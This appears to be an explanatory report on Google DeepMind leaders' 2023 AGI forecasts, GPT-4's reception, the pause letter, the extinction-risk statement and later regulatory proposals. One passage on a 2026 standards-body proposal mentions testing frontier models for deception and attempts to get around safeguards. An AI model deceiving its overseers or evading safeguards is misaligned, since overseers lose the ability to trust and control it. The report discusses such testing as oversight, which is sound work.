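# What Google DeepMind's leaders said in 2023 about how close AGI was

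## GPT-4, Google DeepMind and the call for emergency measures in spring 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. In 2023 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said publicly that AGI could be near. They spoke in the months after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4, while thousands of people were asking AI companies to stop training models stronger than GPT-4.

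Almost as soon as GPT-4 was released, people asked whether it showed that AGI was close enough to justify emergency measures. The statements of Google DeepMind's leaders bear on that question. Emergency measures are exceptional steps, such as halting the training of the strongest models. They do not include testing models for dangerous abilities, funding safety research or passing ordinary laws, because companies can keep building stronger systems in the meantime.

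### GPT-4 and its scores

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023. Such a model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and writes by repeating this prediction. After this training on text, OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on people's judgements of its answers. The model could take in pictures as well as text. OpenAI (2023) did not disclose the model's size, hardware or the make-up of its training data in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had to judge GPT-4 mostly by what it could do.

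GPT-4's exam scores drew the most attention. On a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a test for would-be lawyers in the United States, it scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. OpenAI said it had done no specific training for the exams.

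In the same report, GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile, as GPT-3.5's had been. OpenAI also warned that the model still "hallucinated" (produced fluent falsehoods), made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), a press article published on the day of release, reported both the top-level exam scores and the remaining limitations.

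The bar exam figure was probably the most famous, but a later paper, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found no documented basis for the 90th percentile in OpenAI's report. The number roughly fits the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. The paper estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall among first-time takers, and about the 42nd on the essays. By the same method, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile, so GPT-4 was still a large improvement.

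### The "sparks" claim

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, made a bolder claim. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, called the model a significant step towards AGI. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), they defined AGI as systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", at or above human level.

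In the same month, Bubeck explained on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) what had persuaded him. He had asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to draw diagrams with code. He was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for the model to copy. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable one, with a horn, a tail and legs in place, and he took this as a sign that it had the concept of a unicorn.

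He preferred this kind of probe to a standard test. Exams for people are based on assumptions about the candidate, such as that they will remember today's work tomorrow. With public benchmarks, GPT-4 might have seen the questions and answers during training. So his team made up new tasks. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 offered a plausible plan.

The drawback is that invented tasks depend heavily on the judgement of whoever invents them. Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and said that it had beaten every human user on a set of mock interview questions for programmers at Amazon. In OpenAI's own report, it ranked near the bottom of the Codeforces table. Both results can be right, since interview questions and contest problems test different skills, but "superhuman" fits only the interview result.

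Bubeck openly acknowledged that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not already know how to prove, though he thought it plausible that some system would. It also could not plan ahead. When asked which single digit to change in a short sum to alter the result in a certain way, it would name a digit more or less at random, without trying the options, and then defend the wrong answer. The word "sparks" looks well chosen, because the paper's definition requires both long-term planning and learning from experience. Bubeck said GPT-4 lacked the first, and OpenAI said it lacked the second.

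Others doubted that GPT-4 showed even sparks of general intelligence. OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, quoted two sceptics. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw the paper as an example of companies using the research format for publicity without meeting scientific standards of evaluation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, thought it was unclear whether the text such systems produce reflects anything like human reasoning. Sap's complaint was hard to answer at the time because outside researchers could not rerun the experiments on the early version that Microsoft had used.

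### What the pause letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which this report calls the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published the open letter, which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

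The letter justified the pause by describing a race between labs to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". During the six months, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not ask for a stop to AI research in general. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay there, and suggested using a ceiling on training computation to decide which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4".

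The letter also proposed measures to pursue in parallel with the moratorium: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. None of these requires anyone to stop training. Fortune (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, agreed that AI was too important not to regulate but did not back a moratorium.

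The letter's case for a pause depended only partly on AGI being close. It cited the "sparks" paper and OpenAI's technical report for its claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute said it assumed that AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected", but acknowledged that this might be wrong. To readers who thought AGI was hype, it replied that systems were growing more powerful whatever they were called, that nobody knew the upper limit, and that malicious people could already misuse them.

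Likewise, the fact that Hassabis did not sign the letter doesn't show that he thought AGI was far off. In a passage from a later book, quoted by the LessWrong user williamkiely, he says that "a six-month moratorium doesn't help" because only the signatories would have stopped, China would have had to stop too, and nobody was in a position to monitor it. He thought a pause could even have made things worse. Someone who expected AGI within five years could hold all of these objections, since they concern whether a halt would work.

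The Future of Life Institute answered some of these objections. It argued that very few developers could train such models and that six months was too short for others to catch up. As a precedent, it cited the scientists who halted recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. It also supposed that the leaders of the big labs would like a pause and held back only because of competition. Hassabis later described the pause as a bad idea in itself, which does not fit that guess well.

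### Google DeepMind and the two men

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. On 20 April 2023, four weeks after the date on the pause letter, Google merged it with the Brain team from Google's research division to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he told his staff that AI "and ultimately AGI" could bring one of the greatest transformations in history, and that building it safely called for "greater speed" as well as closer collaboration. He gave no date for AGI, but he clearly meant to go faster at a time when the letter was asking labs like his to stop.

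Legg had been DeepMind's chief scientist since its founding and became chief AGI scientist with the merger. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he also led the company's technical safety team for AGI, which works to ensure that powerful systems behave as their makers intend. Both men knew the technology from the inside, and both had a stake in it, because they worked for a company that was racing OpenAI and preparing a large model of its own, Gemini.

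Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive. In messages to staff of 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*) announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

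Legg was still chief AGI scientist in September 2026, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed the *Financial Times*. He, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika now also head the DeepMind Institute, which Google launched that month to study what AGI would mean for society.

### Who changed their minds in 2023

Forecasters usually give a median date for AGI, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone whose median is 2028 therefore gives a 50% chance that AGI will come later or never.

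Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, had long dismissed the idea that human-level AI might arrive as early as Legg expected. TIME reported that they "abruptly changed their minds" in 2023 and began to predict it within five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Bengio also advised the staff who drafted the pause letter, and he signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

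Legg, by contrast, told TIME that he had arrived at his forecast of 2028 more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind. A sceptic who shortens his forecast in the year a new model appears has probably reacted to something he saw that year, though the profile does not say whether Hinton and Bengio were reacting to GPT-4. Legg's forecast may well be right, and GPT-4 may have made him more confident in it, but he did not derive it from GPT-4, which limits how much it can reveal about that model.

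Hassabis and Legg put their names to four statements in 2023:

- **May 2023:** Hassabis says that AGI could be a few years to a decade away.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which both men sign.
- **October 2023:** Legg repeats his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.
- **November 2023:** Legg and colleagues publish the *Levels of AGI* paper, which grades systems of GPT-4's generation on a scale of progress towards AGI.

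## May 2023: Demis Hassabis's forecast and the statement on extinction risk

On 2 May 2023, seven weeks after GPT-4 came out, Hassabis spoke at the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival in New York. *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023) quotes his forecast for AGI: "I think we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away." Fox Business' *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here* (2023) dates the remark to a Thursday, but its photo caption gives the date as 2 May, which was a Tuesday.

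Hassabis hedged three times in that sentence ("I think", "could" and "maybe") and gave no probability. Taken literally, the sentence means that AGI was possible from about 2026, but it doesn't predict that AGI would arrive by 2033. Fox Business changed his "could" to "will" in its headline. He was more confident that "very capable, very general systems" would arrive in the next few years, but such systems could still fall short of AGI.

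Hassabis based his forecast on recent progress, which he called "pretty incredible". He saw no reason for it to slow down and thought it might even accelerate. He did not list the abilities that AI still lacked or explain how researchers would supply them. He does not mention GPT-4 in either report, and the period he cited, "the last few years", began well before that model's release in March.

Both reports explained AGI in their own words, as human-level AI. Hassabis gave a stricter definition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, describing AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). It isn't clear whether he was using this definition in May 2023, and a looser one would make "a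 few years" a less bold forecast.

He also told the festival audience that developers should proceed cautiously and run "very careful controlled experiments" to learn what their systems do. According to Bove, Hassabis promised that DeepMind's work on AGI would not endanger civilisation any time soon, because the company's priority was putting AI into products. This reassurance is odd, given that he thought AGI could be a few years away. Four weeks later, he signed the statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

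### The 20-year plan

Hassabis has said that he and his co-founders conceived of DeepMind in 2010 as a 20-year project, and that it is on schedule. That schedule ends in 2030, close to the middle of the window he gave in May 2023. He could therefore have given much the same forecast at the festival by following the original plan, even if GPT-4 had never existed.

The plan is weaker evidence than a dated forecast would be, because he described the schedule long afterwards and founders set ambitious targets for many reasons. He also did not always believe in it. In a conversation at Stanford University in May 2026 (transcript published in June by McDowell, 2026), he recalled DeepMind's first attempts to train a program to play the video game Pong using only the pixels on the screen. For months the program could not win a point, and he wondered whether the company was ten or even 20 years too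 early.

Hassabis called the success of language models probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He had not expected transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, to learn language so well from internet text without acting in the world. But the lesson he drew was mostly about competition. Chatbots made AI a product that companies could improve with money and engineering, and this set off the race between them. He said that if he could have chosen, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best researchers could check each other's work. AGI might have taken ten years longer that way, with specialised systems delivering medical and scientific benefits in the meantime.

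GPT-4 may well have made Hassabis more confident, and he clearly thinks chatbots sped up the field, but there is little sign that GPT-4 changed his estimate of when AGI would arrive.

### His forecasts in calendar years

"Five to ten years" is a later date each time someone repeats it, so it helps to convert his forecasts into calendar years.

In June 2025, Burleigh (2025) reported in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* that Hassabis thought Google DeepMind was on track to possibly create AGI in five to ten years. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, and later put AGI five to ten years away. At Stanford in May, he said 2030, plus or minus a year (the automated transcript reads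 "20, 30"). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that he told the Wall Street Journal in October that AGI would take two to three years.

| When he spoke | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | About 2026 to 2033 |
| June 2025 | Possible in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
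| January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | Median about 2030; range 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's 2025 window for AGI was later than his 2023 one. Its earliest date was about four years later, although only two years had passed and models had improved a great deal. I would not read too much into this, since he was speaking loosely both times.

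The two figures from January are not quite consistent either, because a 50% chance by 2030 puts half of the probability before the five-to-ten-year range begins.

Hassabis's forecast shortened sharply only in 2026. Between January and October, the near end of his range moved more than two years closer and the far end more than six. Press accounts disagree about the steps in between. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that he forecast three to five years early in 2026, but in the January Davos transcript he still said five to ten. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and considered computing power the biggest bottleneck.

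His tone changed as well. In January he dismissed Elon Musk's talk of the singularity as very premature, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The singularity usually means a point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. By May he said humanity was in its "foothills", though he used "singularity" more loosely, to mean the era around AGI's arrival. He explained at Stanford that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had become genuinely useful that year, and that several things he had thought were further off were coming together. These remarks concern the systems of 2026. The window he gave in 2023 runs until May 2033, and his latest forecast falls within it.

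### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for AGI. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's great discoveries, then see whether it could make the discovery itself. In the version that 程 dates to February 2026, the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it has to produce Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) gives the same dates. In Kanchwala's version, the knowledge stops at 1911 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

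Either way, the early cut-off keeps the answer out of the training data. Bubeck invented new tasks for GPT-4 for the same reason, but drawing a unicorn in code is much easier than rebuilding physics. At Davos, Hassabis said that coming up with a question or theory is "much much harder" than solving a problem someone else has posed. According to 程, he regards high scores on the industry's standard benchmarks as improvements on narrow tasks. By that standard, GPT-4's bar exam result had almost no bearing on whether AGI was near.

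The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than a modern model learns from, so a system might fail for lack of data, and a pass would be invalid if any later physics had slipped into the training set. Nearly every human would fail too, including most of the physicists of 1905. The test is that hard because his definition, by using the word "all", requires AGI to match the best of human thought, so an AI could do most people's jobs and still not count. His dates therefore refer to a more distant milestone than many people have in mind when they hear "human-level AI", and if he is right, systems that match ordinary people should arrive sooner.

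In January Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. According to Kahn, he named gaps in learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, reasoning, and planning. OpenAI and Bubeck had named some of the same gaps in GPT-4 three years earlier.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for AI scientists and public figures to sign. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

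Hassabis and Legg both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Decoder also named as a signatory David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Meta was notably absent. Hassabis later recalled thinking long and hard before signing.

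The sentence gives no date for AGI, no probability of extinction and no measure to prevent it. Someone who saw a 1% chance of disaster in the next century could sign it, as could someone who expected disaster by 2030. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't settle what to do, because governments handle both mainly through ongoing work such as disease surveillance and arms control, but many also closed schools and borders in 2020.

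CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement's vagueness probably helped with this, because people who disagreed about remedies could all sign. Even so, by signing it, the head of a leading AI laboratory publicly accepted that technology of the kind he was building might kill everyone and that preventing this deserved the attention governments give to nuclear war, though he did not accept that anyone should stop building it.

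### Warning of extinction while building AGI

Hassabis doubted that a halt would work and did not sign the pause letter. Legg does not seem to have signed it either. At the festival in May, Hassabis asked for careful experiments, which a company can run while it continues to train larger models.

htxt, a South African technology site, soon pointed out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed the statement but had not said they would stop developing their models. In July, in the episode *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* of The Verge's podcast Decoder, the interviewer raised with Hassabis the objection that talk of extinction might distract from existing harms, such as AI replacing creative workers and the low pay of people in Kenya and India who label training data.

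Hassabis answered the first criticism fully at Stanford in 2026. He described the laboratories as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each gains ground by spending less time on safety, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone took care. On this view, Google DeepMind could not have made the world much safer by stopping alone in 2023.

The argument reasonably explains why one company would not stop by itself. But a company in a prisoners' dilemma has strong reason to ask for a rule that also binds its rivals, and the extinction statement included no such request. Google DeepMind had also just promised its staff "greater speed". Hassabis suspects that the public detects ulterior motives, such as raising money, in how some of his peers talk about AI.

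### From a climate-style panel to a standards body

In late 2023 Hassabis favoured an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Such a body can report evidence to governments but cannot stop a company from training a model.

By January 2026 Hassabis was more open to slowing down. He said at Davos that "maybe it would be good" to go slightly slower than even his own timeline so that society could get the transition right, but that this would take coordination. Amodei, who expected AGI sooner, replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years. He saw China as the obstacle, because an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Hassabis had objected to the pause letter for much the same reason.

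Hassabis made his most detailed proposal on 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called AGI "probably only a few short years away" and asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models. He based the body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. It would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy only models that passed them in the American market. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities,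 would be exempt.

Most of this is ordinary regulation, since a company could start training its next model during the review. But one clause would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. He had thought the 2023 pause a bad idea, so proposing a slowdown, even as an emergency measure, is a clear change. He did not specify what evidence would trigger it or who would decide. He also did not explain how anyone would monitor training in China, beyond hoping that the American scheme would encourage an international consensus.

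In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described current AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots" and said he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman was among the rivals who praised the idea. The laboratory heads still differed over who should hold the power. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

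In October Hassabis sounded much more wary of regulation. He told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that governments that regulate something nobody yet fully understands will almost certainly get it wrong. Kanchwala noticed a tension between this and what Hassabis had reportedly said in Dublin the week before, when he warned that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards.

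The two positions are compatible if he objects to fixed laws and wants tests that experts can update every few months. At Stanford he had already complained that a rule written two years earlier would be "ancient history", and that leading scientists could not agree on a short list of checks. But his own forecast makes waiting risky. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, governments that wait until they understand the technology have two or three years to learn, and he says progress is advancing faster than understanding.

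## October 2023: Shane Legg repeats his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028

Unlike Hassabis, Legg gave a probability with his date. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he saw "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". EDRM's *Shane Legg’s Vision* (2023) dates the interview to 26 October 2023. Legg had published almost the same forecast before DeepMind existed.

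### An argument from computing power and data

Legg formed his view around 2001, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the claim that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. As both grow, an algorithm that can exploit them becomes more valuable, so researchers have more reason to look for one. A better algorithm makes computing power and data worth more, which draws in investment.

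Legg got the date by extrapolating the trends. He thought that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually "unlock" AGI. In 2023 he told Patel that the field had reached the first of these steps.

That was a good prediction to make in 2001. But the argument gives a date for only one ingredient of AGI, and how long AGI takes to follow is a guess. It also isn't obvious why a human lifetime of data should be the threshold, since language models learn what they know from far more text than any person reads.

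### How 2025 became 2028

The year in Legg's forecast has moved slightly over time. At the end of 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher in London, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to quantify his beliefs, the most likely year (the mode) was still about 2025, but the probability-weighted average (the mean) was 2028, because he gave the 2030s a substantial chance. He put a 90% probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

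Legg later described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. On 31 December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, assuming that "nothing crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war.

Earlier in 2011, Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing experts about the risks of AI, had asked Legg when human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. In this forecast 2028 was the median, whereas on his blog it was the mean. The two forecasts differed more at the 90% mark, which the blog's log-normal curve reaches around 2036, 14 years before the date he gave Kruel.

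Kruel interviewed 37 experts, 20 of whom gave full numerical answers, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists two surveys of conference audiences from the same period, which allow a further comparison.

| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviewees, 2011–12 (medians of 20) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
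| Audience at an AGI conference, 2009 (21 people) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Audience at an Oxford conference on AGI, 2011 (35 people) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

People who attend a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do, and Legg's forecast was even earlier than theirs.

Carl Shulman commented on the 2009 post that if equally well-informed people disagreed, Legg needed a good explanation of why before he could put 90% on an 18-year window. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, before dismissing cognitive science as an unpromising route to AGI. I think Shulman had the better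 of this exchange, because Legg had reasons for his central date but not for being so sure of the range.

*Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post by Al Fin from the time, rejected the whole approach. It argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers and better algorithms would not automatically produce it.

### Two predictions that have come due

In the 2011 post Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed, and to solve simple problems, including new ones.

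By the deadline, researchers had built learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all. The nearest match is DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in 2022. This single network could describe images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not handle sound. Legg correctly predicted the kind of system that was coming but expected it more than two years too early.

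His 2009 post contains another checkable prediction, that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass that mark on the standard public ranking in 2022. Two predictions are a small sample, but he was two or three years too optimistic in both.

### What he thought was missing in 2023

Legg told Patel that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He thought no single achievement, such as a perfect score on MMLU or finishing the video game Minecraft, would show that AGI had arrived. He wanted a broad suite of tests with human scores for comparison. Once a system had passed, people would search for something that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they searched hard and found nothing, he would conclude that "we're probably there".

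This test is much easier to pass than Hassabis's Einstein test, because the machine only has to match ordinary people. It is still demanding, since one clear gap is enough to fail. GPT-4 would have failed on the digit puzzle that Bubeck described.

Legg's main example of a gap was episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it, such as the name of someone you met yesterday. He compared a language model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, to working memory, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts slowly, to the brain's cortex. People also have a hippocampus, which stores particular events quickly, but the models had nothing like it. Longer context windows only partly compensated. He expected the solution to be a new architecture, so by his account larger models alone would not be enough.

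He also thought the models lacked search. AlphaGo found Move 37 against Lee Sedol by identifying an unlikely move and exploring where it led. He thought language models mostly blended what people had already written and would not truly go beyond their training data without powerful search. They also gave the first answer they generated, when a hard decision calls for laying out the options and reasoning through the consequences of each.

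Despite all this, he said, "I don't see any big blockers." He saw fairly clear research paths to fixing most of the faults, including invented facts. His confidence also came from theory. His former supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had described an ideal agent as an extremely good sequence predictor combined with search and a reward signal. Language models are very good sequence predictors, so Legg thought much of the problem was already solved.

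Legg joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, even though he had only said 50%. He added that he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then. Someone who accepts those odds should take AGI by 2028 seriously and also plan for it taking much longer.

### The chance of solving alignment in time

In 2023 Legg also told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve alignment (making powerful AI behave as its makers intend) by 2028. He thought it might be easier than people feared, partly because newer models had already overcome some of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as understanding human values.

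If Legg's two forecasts were independent, they would imply a 15% chance (50% times 30%) that AGI arrives by 2028 with alignment unsolved. They probably aren't independent, and the figure could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how they are related. In 2011, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

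Even so, Legg did not call for a halt. Patel asked whether developers should commit to pausing or slowing down if a model reached certain capabilities before they had met set safety standards. Legg said this was sensible but hard to make concrete. He acknowledged that DeepMind had sped up AI capabilities, though perhaps only a little, since others would soon have made many of the same advances. TIME contrasted his optimism with the view of Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, who argued that risks this large justified halting development.

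### Had he really kept the same forecast?

Legg may have changed his mind between 2011 and 2023 even though he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 both times, because 12 years had passed without AGI. That rules out the early dates in his old forecasts and moves their probability to later dates. The calculation below, which is this report's own, shows what those forecasts imply after this adjustment.

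The log-normal curve has a mode of 15 years and a mean of 18, counting from the start of 2010. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.35. The median is 16.9 years, or late 2026. The curve puts 28% of the probability before late October 2023 and 57% before the start of 2028. Since AGI had not arrived by then, the chance of its arriving by the start of 2028 becomes (57 − 28) / (100 − 28), or about 40%. Counting to the end of 2028 raises it to about 49%.

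The result depends somewhat on the starting date. Counting from 2012, when he last reaffirmed the curve, gives 42% and 51%, while counting from 2000 gives 34% and 41%.

Drawing straight lines between the 10%, 50% and 90% points in Legg's answers to Kruel puts about 33% of the probability before late October 2023. Since AGI had not arrived by then, the updated chance of AGI by 2028 is (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or only about 25%.

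If Legg was working from the log-normal curve, he needed almost no new evidence to say 50% in 2023, and he may not have been much impressed by GPT-4. If he was working from the answers he gave Kruel, his estimate had roughly doubled, and recent language models are the most obvious explanation. He may also have just repeated the number from memory.

### What other researchers expected

Few AI researchers shared his forecast. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* between 5 and 24 October 2023, just before the Patel interview. The respondents' combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

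The gap between 2028 and 2047 overstates the disagreement, because beating human workers at every task is much harder than matching what people typically do. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Those asked to name the year for a 50% chance, as Kruel's interviewees were, put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A separate group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. I would give the 2047 figure limited weight, because people with settled views about AGI would not differ by 70 years over a change of phrasing.

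The researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones were also too late. A contributor to the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that in 2023 the researchers didn't expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably already do so.

Some later forecasts still put AGI decades away. In spring 2026, the median date for AGI on LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). LEAP's definition is also strict: the AI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs.

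### Do company leaders gain from short forecasts?

Readers of *The case for AGI by 2030* also raised the common objection that the heads of AI companies have a motive to say AGI is near. The prospect attracts investors and recruits, and makes the company's product sound like the most important in the world.

The objection doesn't explain where Legg's forecast came from. He had held it for about a decade when he co-founded DeepMind, and it brought him little benefit in those years. In the comments under his 2009 post, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. He had also acted on the forecast by returning to university in 2003 to take a doctorate in AGI.

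People who expect AGI soon are the most likely to start AGI companies, so when the founders of several laboratories agree that it is near, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast made sincerely can also become harder to move to a later date once the forecaster's career depends on it.

Company leaders' track record is a better guide to the reliability of their forecasts than their motives are. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Nearly everyone else had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Todd also underestimated progress. He had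 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

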